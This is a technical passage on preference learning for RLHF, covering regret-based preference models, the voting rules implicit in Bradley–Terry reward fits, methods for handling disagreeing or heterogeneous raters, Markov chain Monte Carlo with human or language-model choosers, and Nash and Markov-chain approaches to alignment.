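A reward can also be wrong because the developer has misunderstood what the rater is judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward collected during each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls this total the partial return and gives an example with two clips. In the first, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape reduces the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

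Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position),

where the value of a position is the total reward that an ideal player would still collect from there. The probability of choosing clip a over clip b is then σ(regret of b − regret of a).

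Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its goal, and it starts five steps away, so the starting value is −5. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and the clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other it takes two steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts a 50–50 split. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

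Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by regret always identify a reward function with the same optimal behavior as the true one, whereas comparisons generated by partial return may not. For example, suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Changing that reward to +1 adds the same amount to every clip of the same length, so the probability of choosing one such clip over another doesn't change. But the robot would now maximize its reward by never reaching the goal.

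Risk can cause the same problem if raters never make errors. Suppose a safe action earns nothing and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. A rater who judges only results ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11 points, but the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare clips of a delivery agent moving around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep cost 50. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better behavior. This was a single, simple task in which people could easily see the best route. In harder tasks, raters may not know the best move and so can't judge regret accurately. People may judge luck as well as decisions, for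 example by preferring a clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins.

The criticism matters less for ordinary chatbot training. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start in the same place, end the task and have predictable results. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, so they differ in regret by the same amount as they differ in reward.

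The models can give different results when the conversation continues. A short clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer later, and a rater may give it credit for that. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of treating this credit as immediate reward. If raters judge regret, the fitted score measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. An accurate score still identifies the best next action, but it is not the reward for that action.

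Developers who train agents on long tasks therefore need to decide what raters should judge when they see only part of the work. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question.

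## Handling raters who disagree

Most preference data sets combine choices from many people, but developers usually fit one score per answer, as if a single rater had made all the choices. When raters disagree, fitting combines their conflicting choices into one set of scores, so it works like a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains such a rule, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

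### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers ABC, the other 40 percent rank them BCA, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to every other answer, so A wins each pairwise majority vote and is the Condorcet winner. But if raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest score and predicts that B beats A 58 percent of the time. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, a model trained with RLHF would then give B about 21 times as often as A.

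An option's average share of wins is called its Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit always ranks options by Borda count if the pairs are sampled uniformly, the data are unlimited and each option can have any score. This is because the best fit matches each option's expected wins to its actual wins. If option A scores higher than option B, the model gives A a better chance than B against every third option, and a better than even chance against B itself. A's expected wins are therefore higher than B's, so its actual wins must be higher too.

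Choosing B has some merit here, since no rater ranks it last, whereas 40 percent rank A last. The Borda count tends to favor such compromises. But B leads only because the data include C, which every rater ranks below B. Without C, A would score higher than B.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average share of wins would fall to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50 percent, so A would win with 60 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count.

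### Strong preferences of a minority

The Borda count also ignores how much each rater gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of the raters have high incomes and would rate the chatbot's usefulness at 5 without this information and 4 with it. The other 20 percent would rate it at 0 without the information and 5 with it. Mentioning the grant raises the average rating from 4.0 to 4.2, but 80 percent of raters prefer the response that leaves it out, so the pooled fit gives the response that mentions it the lower score.

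Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of analysis can always identify the option with the higher average value, even from unlimited comparisons, because a rater who gains 5 points from an option makes the same choice as one who gains 1. The pooled fit ranks options by average value if the disagreement works like ordinary noise, identically distributed for every option and independent across options. Ignoring how strongly raters prefer an option can also be an advantage, since it stops a few people with extreme views from dominating the result.

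### What the fit guarantees

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. It evaluates voting rules by conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) applies four of these conditions to maximum-likelihood fits of single-score models, including the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models. The table restates the four conditions as requirements for scoring language-model responses.

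| Condition | What it requires | Does the fit satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If all raters prefer response a to b, b must not score higher | Yes, given enough comparisons from each rater |
| Monotonicity | Another vote for a over b must not weaken a, or strengthen b, relative to any response | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority choices form a ranking, the scores must follow it | No |
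| Separability | If separate fits to two groups both put a above b, the joint fit must too | No |

Pareto efficiency holds because if b scored higher than a, swapping their scores would make the data more likely. Monotonicity, which guarantees that a rater's choice of a over b never counts against a, was harder to prove because one extra vote can shift the scores of all the responses.

Noothigattu and colleagues show that the fitted ranking can contradict a majority. In their example, a beats b in three of five comparisons and c in three of five, while b beats c in ten of 11. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c. Despite the narrow majority for a over b, b ranks first because the fit raises its score to match the large majority for b over c.

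If raters compare three options in pairs, and every set of three percentages whose majorities form a ranking is equally likely, the Bradley–Terry fit disagrees with the majority ranking 16.6 percent of the time and Thurstone's model 17.8 percent. In half of the Bradley–Terry disagreements, the Condorcet winner, which a majority prefers to each other option, isn't ranked first. Real percentages may not be distributed this way, so these figures don't estimate how often reward models fail.

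Separability can fail when groups compare different pairs. Suppose raters in each of two countries choose a over c six times out of ten. In the first country c also beats b 100 times out of 101, and in the second b beats a 100 times out of 101. Each country's fit puts a above c, but the joint fit puts c first, because c nearly always beats b and b nearly always beats a. Noothigattu and colleagues find this result sensible. The Bradley–Terry fit can't fail this way if each group compares every pair equally often, because it then ranks alternatives by their Borda counts, and the groups' counts add.

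Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn that training a reward model differs from holding an election. Voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas each rater sees only a few responses and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate the conditions to cover unseen responses and the whole population the raters come from. Unanimity, for example, requires the reward model to value a above b by more than some margin if everyone in that population does. Their version of Condorcet consistency uses the average difference in value, which they say captures the idea of a majority. But an average can contradict a majority, as the Pell Grant example shows.

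The guarantees in the table also assume that each response has its own score. If the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, even Pareto efficiency can fail.

### One rater per comparison

RLHF works well even though the fit can overrule majorities. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to developers usually paying only one rater to judge each pair, which makes every recorded percentage either 0 or 100. A response that beats all the others then has the most wins possible, so it gets the highest score. If all the recorded choices fit a single ranking, the scores follow that ranking.

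Xiao and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires ranking first any response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Pareto efficiency can still fail. For example, if one rater's choices among three responses form a cycle, all three get equal scores, even though every recorded comparison of the first two favors the first.

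The proof shows that the scores agree with the recorded choices, but when only one rater judges each pair, the recorded choice may differ from the population's majority choice. If a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair in the opening example, B beats both other answers 40 percent of the time, A beats both others 36 percent of the time, and the choices form a cycle the rest of the time. If there are many prompts like this and the reward model can't tell them apart, it fits the pooled percentages, and B comes first again. The result therefore only weakly explains why RLHF succeeds when raters disagree systematically.

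When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their answers with a single majority vote. The reward-model loss stays the same but uses only one choice per pair:

the sum of −ln σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all pairs in which most raters prefer a to b.

This loss ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is the Copeland rule. In the opening example, A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none. If every rater has a complete ranking, the loss satisfies Pareto efficiency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. It also satisfies majority consistency, which requires the favorite of more than half the raters to come first.

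Using majority votes requires many more labels. If 60 percent of people prefer A to B, a vote among three random raters matches the majority preference only 65 percent of the time, while a vote among 101 matches it 98 percent of the time. Majority votes also discard the margins, so a 51 percent majority counts as much as a 99 percent one. When the majorities form a ranking, the best-fitting scores are infinite, so regularization has to determine the gaps between scores, which RLHF depends on.

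Even a perfect record of what most raters prefer omits what the minority prefers. Xiao and colleagues argue that if 60 percent of raters prefer one of two responses, a language model should give it 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. With more responses, their strongest criterion, group preference matching, divides the raters into groups whose choices each fit the Bradley–Terry model. It then averages the response probabilities that match each group's preferences, weighted by group size. RLHF fails this criterion. In the opening example, the criterion requires A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, but turning the pooled scores into probabilities with Luce's formula gives A 38 percent, B 51 percent and C 11 percent.

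The target seems to depend on how raters are divided into groups, although Xiao and colleagues state that every valid division gives the same one. Suppose one rater ranks three responses ABC and another ranks them CBA. If they are treated as one group, they split evenly on every pair, so each response gets a third. If they are treated as two groups, A and C get half each and B gets nothing. In practice, the paper suggests using the share of raters who rank each response first, which avoids the ambiguity.

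### Measuring disagreement

Before choosing a remedy, developers can check how much raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

p(a,b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)).

One way to model disagreement between raters is to use Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each response. The model treats the noise as independent because correlated tastes can't be inferred from pairwise comparisons. The share of total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means indicates how consistent the data are.

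One test of this used HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share was 89 percent for the helpfulness data, 77 percent for the harmlessness data and 53 percent for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without data on which instructions each rater had followed.

The ranges can also make a system more cautious. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13 percent of the time, while accuracy on helpfulness questions fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, because the same model preferred the harmful answer 32 percent of the time when it used average scores.

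### A few types of rater

A range of scores shows that people disagree but not what any one person wants. To learn that, developers need to know which comparisons came from the same rater. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, sort raters into a fixed number of clusters:

1. Fit a set of features that all raters share, using everyone's comparisons.
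2. Find one set of feature weights per cluster that makes the raters' choices as likely as possible, with each rater assigned to the cluster that explains their choices best.
3. Train a separate language model for each cluster.

Raters don't have to say which group they belong to, but each must make enough comparisons to reveal it. Using more groups fits each person more closely but leaves less data for each group. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss that reflects this trade-off. Halving the part of this bound that depends on the number of comparisons per rater takes about 16 times as many comparisons. Halving their bound for learning each rater's own weights takes only about four times as many, but that approach means training a language model for every person.

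### A hidden variable for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses one reward model for everyone but gives it a description of the user. A neural network called an encoder turns a few of the user's comparisons into a list of numbers, z. The reward model scores an answer using both its text and z. The researchers train the encoder and reward model together to predict the same user's other choices, with a penalty that keeps z from storing more detail than it needs. The system adapts to a new user after they answer two to eight survey questions, without further training.

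The table shows how often small reward models based on GPT-2 predicted users' choices correctly.

| Data | Pooled Bradley–Terry | Distributional | Hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs on which users disagree | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback, four kinds of user | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The design of these tests favors personalization. The researchers simulated all the users and removed UltraFeedback pairs on which every user agreed, so a pooled model had little chance of doing well. The method still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the survey answers were wrong, but it only matched the pooled model on data without such disagreements.

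Comparisons don't put different users' scores on a common scale, which made it harder for Poddar and colleagues to train one system for everyone. They solved this in their robot experiments by replacing each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others. This is the Borda count again, but calculated separately for each user.

### Separate rewards, then one decision

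Sometimes a single language model must serve everybody. Park and colleagues also propose fitting a reward for each rater first and then combining the rewards by an explicit rule:

combined reward = (1/α) × ln(the average of e^(α × reward) over all raters).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. It approaches the worst-off rater's reward when α is very negative and the best-off rater's reward when α is very positive. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant scores higher under both the average (4.2 to 4.0) and the worst-off rule (4 to 0).

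Estimating a separate reward for each rater lets developers choose explicitly how to weigh raters against each other. But this requires enough comparisons from each rater, and developers must assume that one point of reward means the same for everyone, which the comparisons can't confirm.

This approach doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. In another version, raters report how likely they think each answer should be. Suppose one rater wants a 60–40 split between two answers and all the others want 20–80. Under the worst-off rule, honest reports give a split of 33–67. If the first rater claims to want 87–13, the result is 60–40. Park and colleagues show that charging raters for the harm their reports do to others would make honest reporting their best strategy, though AI developers normally pay raters rather than charge them.

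### Weighting by population share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a model that gives each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise percentages can't determine these shares exactly, but they set upper limits. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each other answer, so A's share can't exceed the lowest percentage it receives in any pairwise comparison. The method sets each answer's probability to its limit divided by the sum of all the limits.

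The limits found earlier for the running data are 60 percent for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. They add up to 120 percent, so the method divides each by 1.2 and gives A 50 percent of the time, B 33 and C 17. Every answer then gets at least 1/1.2, or 83 percent, of its true share. In the opening example, the limits are 60, 40 and 0, which match the true shares.

This approach needs no information about who made each comparison, but it needs reliable percentages for each pair. It also limits manipulation, because a group with 20 percent of the raters cannot push its favorite above 60 percent.

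Kim and colleagues compared the method with RLHF on movie recommendations and with DPO on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows win rates against a random movie or the original language model. Representation is calculated by dividing how often the system gives each answer by the share of raters who rank that answer first, then taking the lowest result.

| Task | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, RLHF or DPO | Representation, proportional | Representation, RLHF or DPO |
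|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 60% | 78% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Favorite colors | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Answers at different levels of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Answers in different styles | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The movie rankings came from 1,297 real people, but the researchers simulated the raters for the other tasks. Proportional answers lowered approval a lot for movies and colors and very little for the last two tasks. Some loss of approval is unavoidable, because a system that always gives the Condorcet winner never gives a minority its favorite. Kim and colleagues include a setting for moving gradually between proportional answers and the Condorcet winner.

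### When to pool

Pooling makes the most sense when people would agree if they judged carefully. Their errors then partly cancel out, and each person needs to make only a few comparisons. Pooling can also make sense when one decision has to apply to everyone. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project that pooled online workers' choices between pairs of kidney patients to help decide whom an exchange should prioritize. The exchange can't apply a different ranking for each citizen, and a model fitted to the pooled choices at least respects unanimous preferences and responds to every vote in the right direction.

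The noise in probabilistic choice models was meant to describe one person's imprecise judgment, and Noothigattu and colleagues call applying it to a group a "leap of faith". A food charity instead fitted a separate model to each stakeholder and combined the models' predictions with a Borda vote. Pooling everyone's comparisons uses the same voting rule, but the charity's organizers chose it openly and could see who disagreed with the result.

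For chatbots, the right treatment depends on what raters disagree about. If they disagree about how long an answer should be, each user can have the length they prefer. If 20 percent of raters believe a false claim, a chatbot shouldn't repeat it to 20 percent of users, so proportional weighting would be a mistake. None of these methods can distinguish a difference in taste from a shared factual error, because both produce stable disagreement. Developers have to make that distinction themselves, which is easier if they record which rater made each comparison and ask some raters to explain their choices.

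## Using choices as steps of a sampling algorithm

The methods so far treat choices as data for fitting a model. Another approach uses each choice as one step of a random walk through the options. If the rater follows Luce's rule, the walk visits each option in proportion to its strength, so nobody has to estimate the strengths first. This is useful when there are far too many options to compare, such as all possible drawings of a giraffe.

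### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo methods learn about a probability distribution by drawing random samples from it. This is hard when we know only how much weight each option has relative to another. To turn weights into probabilities we would have to divide by their total, and nobody can add up the weights of every possible drawing. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which we met as a way to fit scores, needs only the ratio of two weights at a time:

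1. Start at any option x.
2. Propose another option y at random. The simplest proposals are symmetric, which means that the program proposes y from x as often as it proposes x from y.
3. Move to y with some acceptance probability, and otherwise stay at x.
4. Record the current option and return to step 2.

The acceptance probability must make the target distribution π the chain's stationary distribution. It does so if every pair of options satisfies detailed balance:

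π(x) × (probability of moving from x to y) = π(y) × (probability of moving from y to x).

As in the token theory of preferences, moves in each direction between two options then balance, so the distribution stays the same. If the chain can get from every option to every other and isn't periodic, its distribution approaches π from any starting point.

Several acceptance rules satisfy detailed balance. The best known, the Metropolis rule, always accepts y if it is more probable than x, and otherwise accepts it with probability π(y)/π(x). A. A. Barker proposed another in 1965, which accepts y with probability

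π(y) / (π(x) + π(y)).

### Luce's rule is Barker's rule

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) pointed out that Barker's formula is the same as Luce's rule for two options. A person who follows Luce's rule can therefore make the acceptance decisions. The computer shows the current option and a proposal, and the person's choice becomes the next current option. The stationary distribution is proportional to the strengths v.

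Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and the program proposes each of the two options other than the current one with probability 1/2. If the chain is at A and the program proposes B, the rater picks B with probability 2/(4 + 2) = 1/3. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The other transition probabilities are calculated the same way.

| Current option | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
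|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/15 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C | 2/5 | 1/3 | 4/15 |

The strengths add up to 7, so the stationary distribution should be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Detailed balance holds for all three pairs:

- A and B: 4/7 × 1/6 = 2/7 × 1/3 = 2/21
- A and C: 4/7 × 1/10 = 1/7 × 2/5 = 2/35
- B and C: 2/7 × 1/6 = 1/7 × 1/3 = 1/21

Even if the chain starts at C, the worst option, the probabilities after four choices are 56, 29 and 15 percent, within one percentage point of the target.

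The proposals must be symmetric for this to work. Suppose A, B and C lie in a row and the program proposes only neighbors. If it always proposes B from A or C, and proposes A and C equally often from B, the chain spends 4/9 of its time at A, 4/9 at B and 1/9 at C, so B looks as good as A. *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) avoids this by letting the program propose options beyond the end of the row. The program rejects these without asking the person and counts another visit to the current option.

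### Raters who don't follow Luce's rule

People may choose the stronger option more reliably than Luce's rule predicts. Sanborn and Griffiths describe this by raising each strength to a power γ, so that the rater picks y over x with probability v(y)^γ / (v(x)^γ + v(y)^γ). The exponent γ has the same effect as 1/β in RLHF. The stationary distribution is then proportional to v^γ. With γ = 2, the weights in the example become 16, 4 and 1, so A's share rises from 57 to 76 percent and C's falls from 14 to 5. The stationary distribution still ranks the options correctly, but we can't tell how much stronger one is than another unless we know γ. If the rater always picks the stronger option, the chain reaches A and stays there.

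There may also be no set of strengths that fits the choices. With three options and uniform proposals, detailed balance is possible only if the choices satisfy the product rule, which the running data (60, 60 and 80 percent) do not. The chain still has a stationary distribution, with 53 percent of its time at A, 31 percent at B and 16 percent at C. The fitted Bradley–Terry strengths give similar shares of 53, 30 and 17 percent. However, the chain's moves between each pair of options do not balance. In 1,000 steps, it moves from A to B about 105 times and from B to A about 93 times, with the same surplus from B to C and from C to A.

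If choices form a cycle, the time the chain spends at each option can be misleading. Suppose raters pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. By symmetry, the chain spends a third of its time at each option, as it would if the raters tossed a coin. But it moves from A to C twice as often as from C to A, so counting moves in each direction would reveal the cycle.

Sanborn and colleagues also consider raters who remember which option they picked last. If a rater sometimes keeps the current option without comparing it to the proposal, every move becomes less likely by the same factor, so the chain slows down but its stationary distribution doesn't change. A preference for novelty does change the distribution. If the rater accepts the proposal automatically on half the trials, the shares in the example flatten from 57, 29 and 14 percent to about 41, 33 and 27 percent.

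### Experiments with people

Psychologists have mostly used the method to study categories. A category can be described by how strongly each possible object belongs to it, and the chain then collects typical members. Sanborn and Griffiths argue that people will follow Luce's rule if they are asked the right question. Suppose someone knows that one of two fish came from a fish farm and has no other reason to favor either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was the first fish is that fish's probability under the fish-farm distribution, divided by the sum of both fishes' probabilities under that distribution. If people choose each fish with a probability equal to its chance of being the farmed one, they follow Barker's rule.

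To test this, Sanborn and Griffiths taught 50 people a category with a known distribution. Ocean fish could have any height within a range, while the heights of farmed fish followed a normal distribution. Its mean was 3.66 or 4.72 centimeters and its standard deviation was 1.3 or 3.1 millimeters, depending on the group. People then chose between pairs of fish in three interleaved chains of 80 choices each. The researchers excluded ten people, eight of them because their chains never crossed, and dropped the first 20 choices from each remaining chain.

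The average heights in the chains matched the training well, and people who had learned the wider distribution produced more varied fish. The chains were too spread out, though, perhaps because people can't see differences of a millimeter or two precisely. In another experiment by Sanborn and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 3.9 millimeters, neither the mean nor the spread differed significantly from the training for any of three wordings of the question.

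In the next experiment, which had no known answer to check against, eight people built up giraffes, horses, cats and dogs from stick figures with nine adjustable features, such as neck length and tail angle. Each animal took up less than one part in 10,000 of the space of possible figures, so asking people to rate random figures would have wasted nearly every question. For comparison, the same people sorted random stick figures from a narrower range into the four animals, and the researchers averaged the figures in each group. Another 80 people preferred the average figure from the chains to the one from sorting 99 percent of the time for giraffes, 73 percent for horses and 69 percent for dogs, but only 25 percent for cats.

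### Replacing the choice with a slider

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. The researcher also has to decide how far proposals should jump. Small jumps explore slowly, while large ones mostly land on poor options that people reject. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison et al., 2020) addresses both problems by replacing the choice with a slider.

Gibbs sampling is a form of MCMC that redraws one feature at a time from its distribution given the others. To find the color of lavender, for example, one person moves a hue slider until the color looks most like lavender. The next person starts from that color and adjusts its saturation, and another adjusts its lightness. If each position on the slider has a score ℓ plus independent double exponential noise, and people stop at the position that seems best, they choose a position with probability proportional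 to e^(γℓ), which is Luce's rule applied to every position at once. The stationary distribution over whole colors is also proportional to e^(γℓ).

Harrison and colleagues compared the two methods on eight words, including "chocolate", "lemon" and "sunset", with 422 participants and five chains of 30 steps per word. New participants then rated how well the colors matched the words. The slider chains reached good colors faster and ended with higher ratings. This advantage remained when the researchers allowed for the extra time sliders take, and when they varied the proposal width and the question for the binary choices. Averaging ten people's slider positions at each step raised the ratings further, but required ten times as many responses.

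High ratings don't quite show that a chain samples correctly, since a faithful sample of lavenders should include some mediocre ones. Averaging reduces noise, so it acts like a higher γ and moves the method from sampling toward searching for the best color. The slider also relies on a stronger assumption than the binary choice. Sanborn and colleagues note that Luce's rule fits choices between two options well but doesn't seem to extend to choices among more than two. Neighboring slider positions are nearly identical, like the red and blue buses, so their noise is unlikely to be independent.

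The method works on more complicated material if a few features can describe it. In another study, 134 people adjusted the two intervals of a three-note chord to make it as pleasant as possible. The results clustered at the intervals of the Western scale, although the slider allowed any pitch. For faces, Harrison and colleagues let people adjust ten features of an image generator. One pass through all ten was enough to produce faces that others rated as fitting words such as "serious". But the chain can only visit faces that the generator produces, so the results reflect the generator's biases as well as the participants' stereotypes.

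### Language models as the chooser

A language model can make the choices instead of a person. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) ran both kinds of chain with GPT-4, asking which of two colors better matched an object. One in ten proposed colors was drawn at random from the whole range so that the chain could make large jumps. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) combines the two approaches for models that judge images. It changes one feature at a time, as Gibbs sampling does, but asks the model to choose between the old and new images instead of setting a slider.

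The samples are correct only if the model chooses with the correct probabilities. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) states this condition for a procedure in which a language model fills in missing values, such as entries in a record, by choosing between the current value and a random candidate. The model must pick the candidate with the probability given by Barker's rule. A model that always gives its most likely answer would move to a value it favors and stay there. To avoid this, the paper proposes a second version, Gambling Gibbs, in which the model only has to judge whether the candidate's plausibility passes a threshold. Because the threshold is random, a candidate that should be chosen 30 percent of the time passes that often, even if the model's judgments are deterministic.

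Position effects also distort the chain. If the program randomizes the order of the two options, an answer that depends only on position is equally likely to select either one, which makes the stationary distribution flatter than it should be.

The same idea could apply to a language model's own answers. The program would draw each proposal from the reference model, independently of the current answer, and a rater who follows Luce's rule would choose between the proposal and the current answer. These proposals are not symmetric, but detailed balance still holds for a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) × v(y). If the reward is ln v, this is the target distribution of RLHF with β = 1. The chain converges to it without a reward model, but the rater must make many choices for every prompt.

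### Nash learning from human feedback

Two recent methods still compare answers, but a neural network makes the comparison. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model, which reads two answers to a prompt and predicts how often people prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent cyclic preferences. It also depends less on which pairs raters compared, because with enough data and a flexible enough network, each prediction is the choice probability for that pair.

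Without a reward, developers need another goal for training. Munos and colleagues define a game in which two players each choose a language model, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its model's answer. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching models. Because the game is symmetric, people prefer an equilibrium model's answer to any other model's at least half the time.

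The main example has three answers and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, type 2 always prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 always prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of people, the equilibrium gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 percent, while the model that maximizes the Bradley–Terry reward always gives answer 1. If the shares change to 36, 32 and 32 percent, the equilibrium probabilities change only to 32, 32 and 36 percent, but the reward-maximizing model now always gives answer 2.

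The contrast is weaker in practice, because the rewards in this example are nearly equal and RLHF penalizes moving away from the reference model. With 30, 35 and 35 percent, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, RLHF would give the three answers about 45, 23 and 32 percent of the time. The equilibrium doesn't always produce variety either. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, as with A in the running data, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that answer. This solves the earlier problem with a draft B, its misspelled copy C and an unrelated answer A. Most raters prefer A to each draft, so the equilibrium picks A however often the copy appears in the data.

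Munos and colleagues add the usual penalty, with strength τ, and prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. Blend the current model with the reference model by multiplying powers of their probabilities.
2. Starting from the blend, multiply each answer's probability by e^(η × win rate against the blend), where η is the step size, and rescale.

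"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that after T rounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the current model is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Many algorithms for games guarantee convergence only for an average of all past models, so developers would have to store those models. The proof covers tables of probabilities, not neural networks, and the bound is loose. With τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 80,000 rounds to fall to 0.01.

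On a summarization task judged by a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, the best Nash-MD version beat an RLHF baseline 60 percent of the time. A version trained only against the original model beat the baseline 15 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that their method is better than RLHF, since the two relied on different learned models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the guarantees to models with adjustable parameters instead of a table. It also finds that simple self-play, in which a model trains against itself, may be unstable, and adds a term to stabilize it.

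### Markov Chain from Human Feedback

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, return to the random walk. Their method, Markov Chain from Human Feedback (MCHF), moves from answer x to answer y with probability

P(x,y) = π_ref(y) × e^(U(x,y)) / Z(x),

where U(x,y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no separate step of proposing and accepting. The chain draws its next answer from the reference model's whole range, tilted toward answers that people prefer to the current one.

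A natural choice for U(x,y) is the logarithm of the odds that y beats x. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this equals r(y) − r(x). The factor e^(−r(x)) is the same for every y, so it cancels against Z(x), leaving probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)). The next answer then doesn't depend on the current one, and a single step samples from the RLHF solution with β = 1. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1 and the reference is uniform, the chain moves to them with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, whatever the current answer is. If U is the choice probability minus one half, as in Nash learning, the next answer is only approximately independent of the current one, and only when the gaps between scores are small.

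When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the speed depends on how badly. Let d be the largest error that remains when we approximate U(x,y) as closely as possible by a sum g(x) + f(y). Koriyama and Liang prove that every step multiplies the distance to the stationary distribution by at most

c = min(1 − e^(−2d), d).

The distance here is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. For three answers, d is a third of the absolute value of the sum of U around the cycle. In the running data, the log odds around the cycle are −0.405, −0.405 and 1.386, so d is 0.19 and each step removes at least 81 percent of the remaining distance.

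Suppose the preferences form a real cycle, in which raters choose A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent and C over A 60 percent. From A, the weights for A, B and C are 1, 1/4 and 3/2, so the chain moves to C 55 percent of the time. From B it moves to A 71 percent of the time, and from C it moves to B 47 percent of the time. The table uses a uniform reference model. The reward in its first row is each answer's average log odds of being chosen over answers from the reference model, with a comparison against itself counted as zero.

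| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the average log odds as reward, β = 1 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| MCHF after one step | 43% | 25% | 33% |
| MCHF after two steps | 40% | 24% | 36% |
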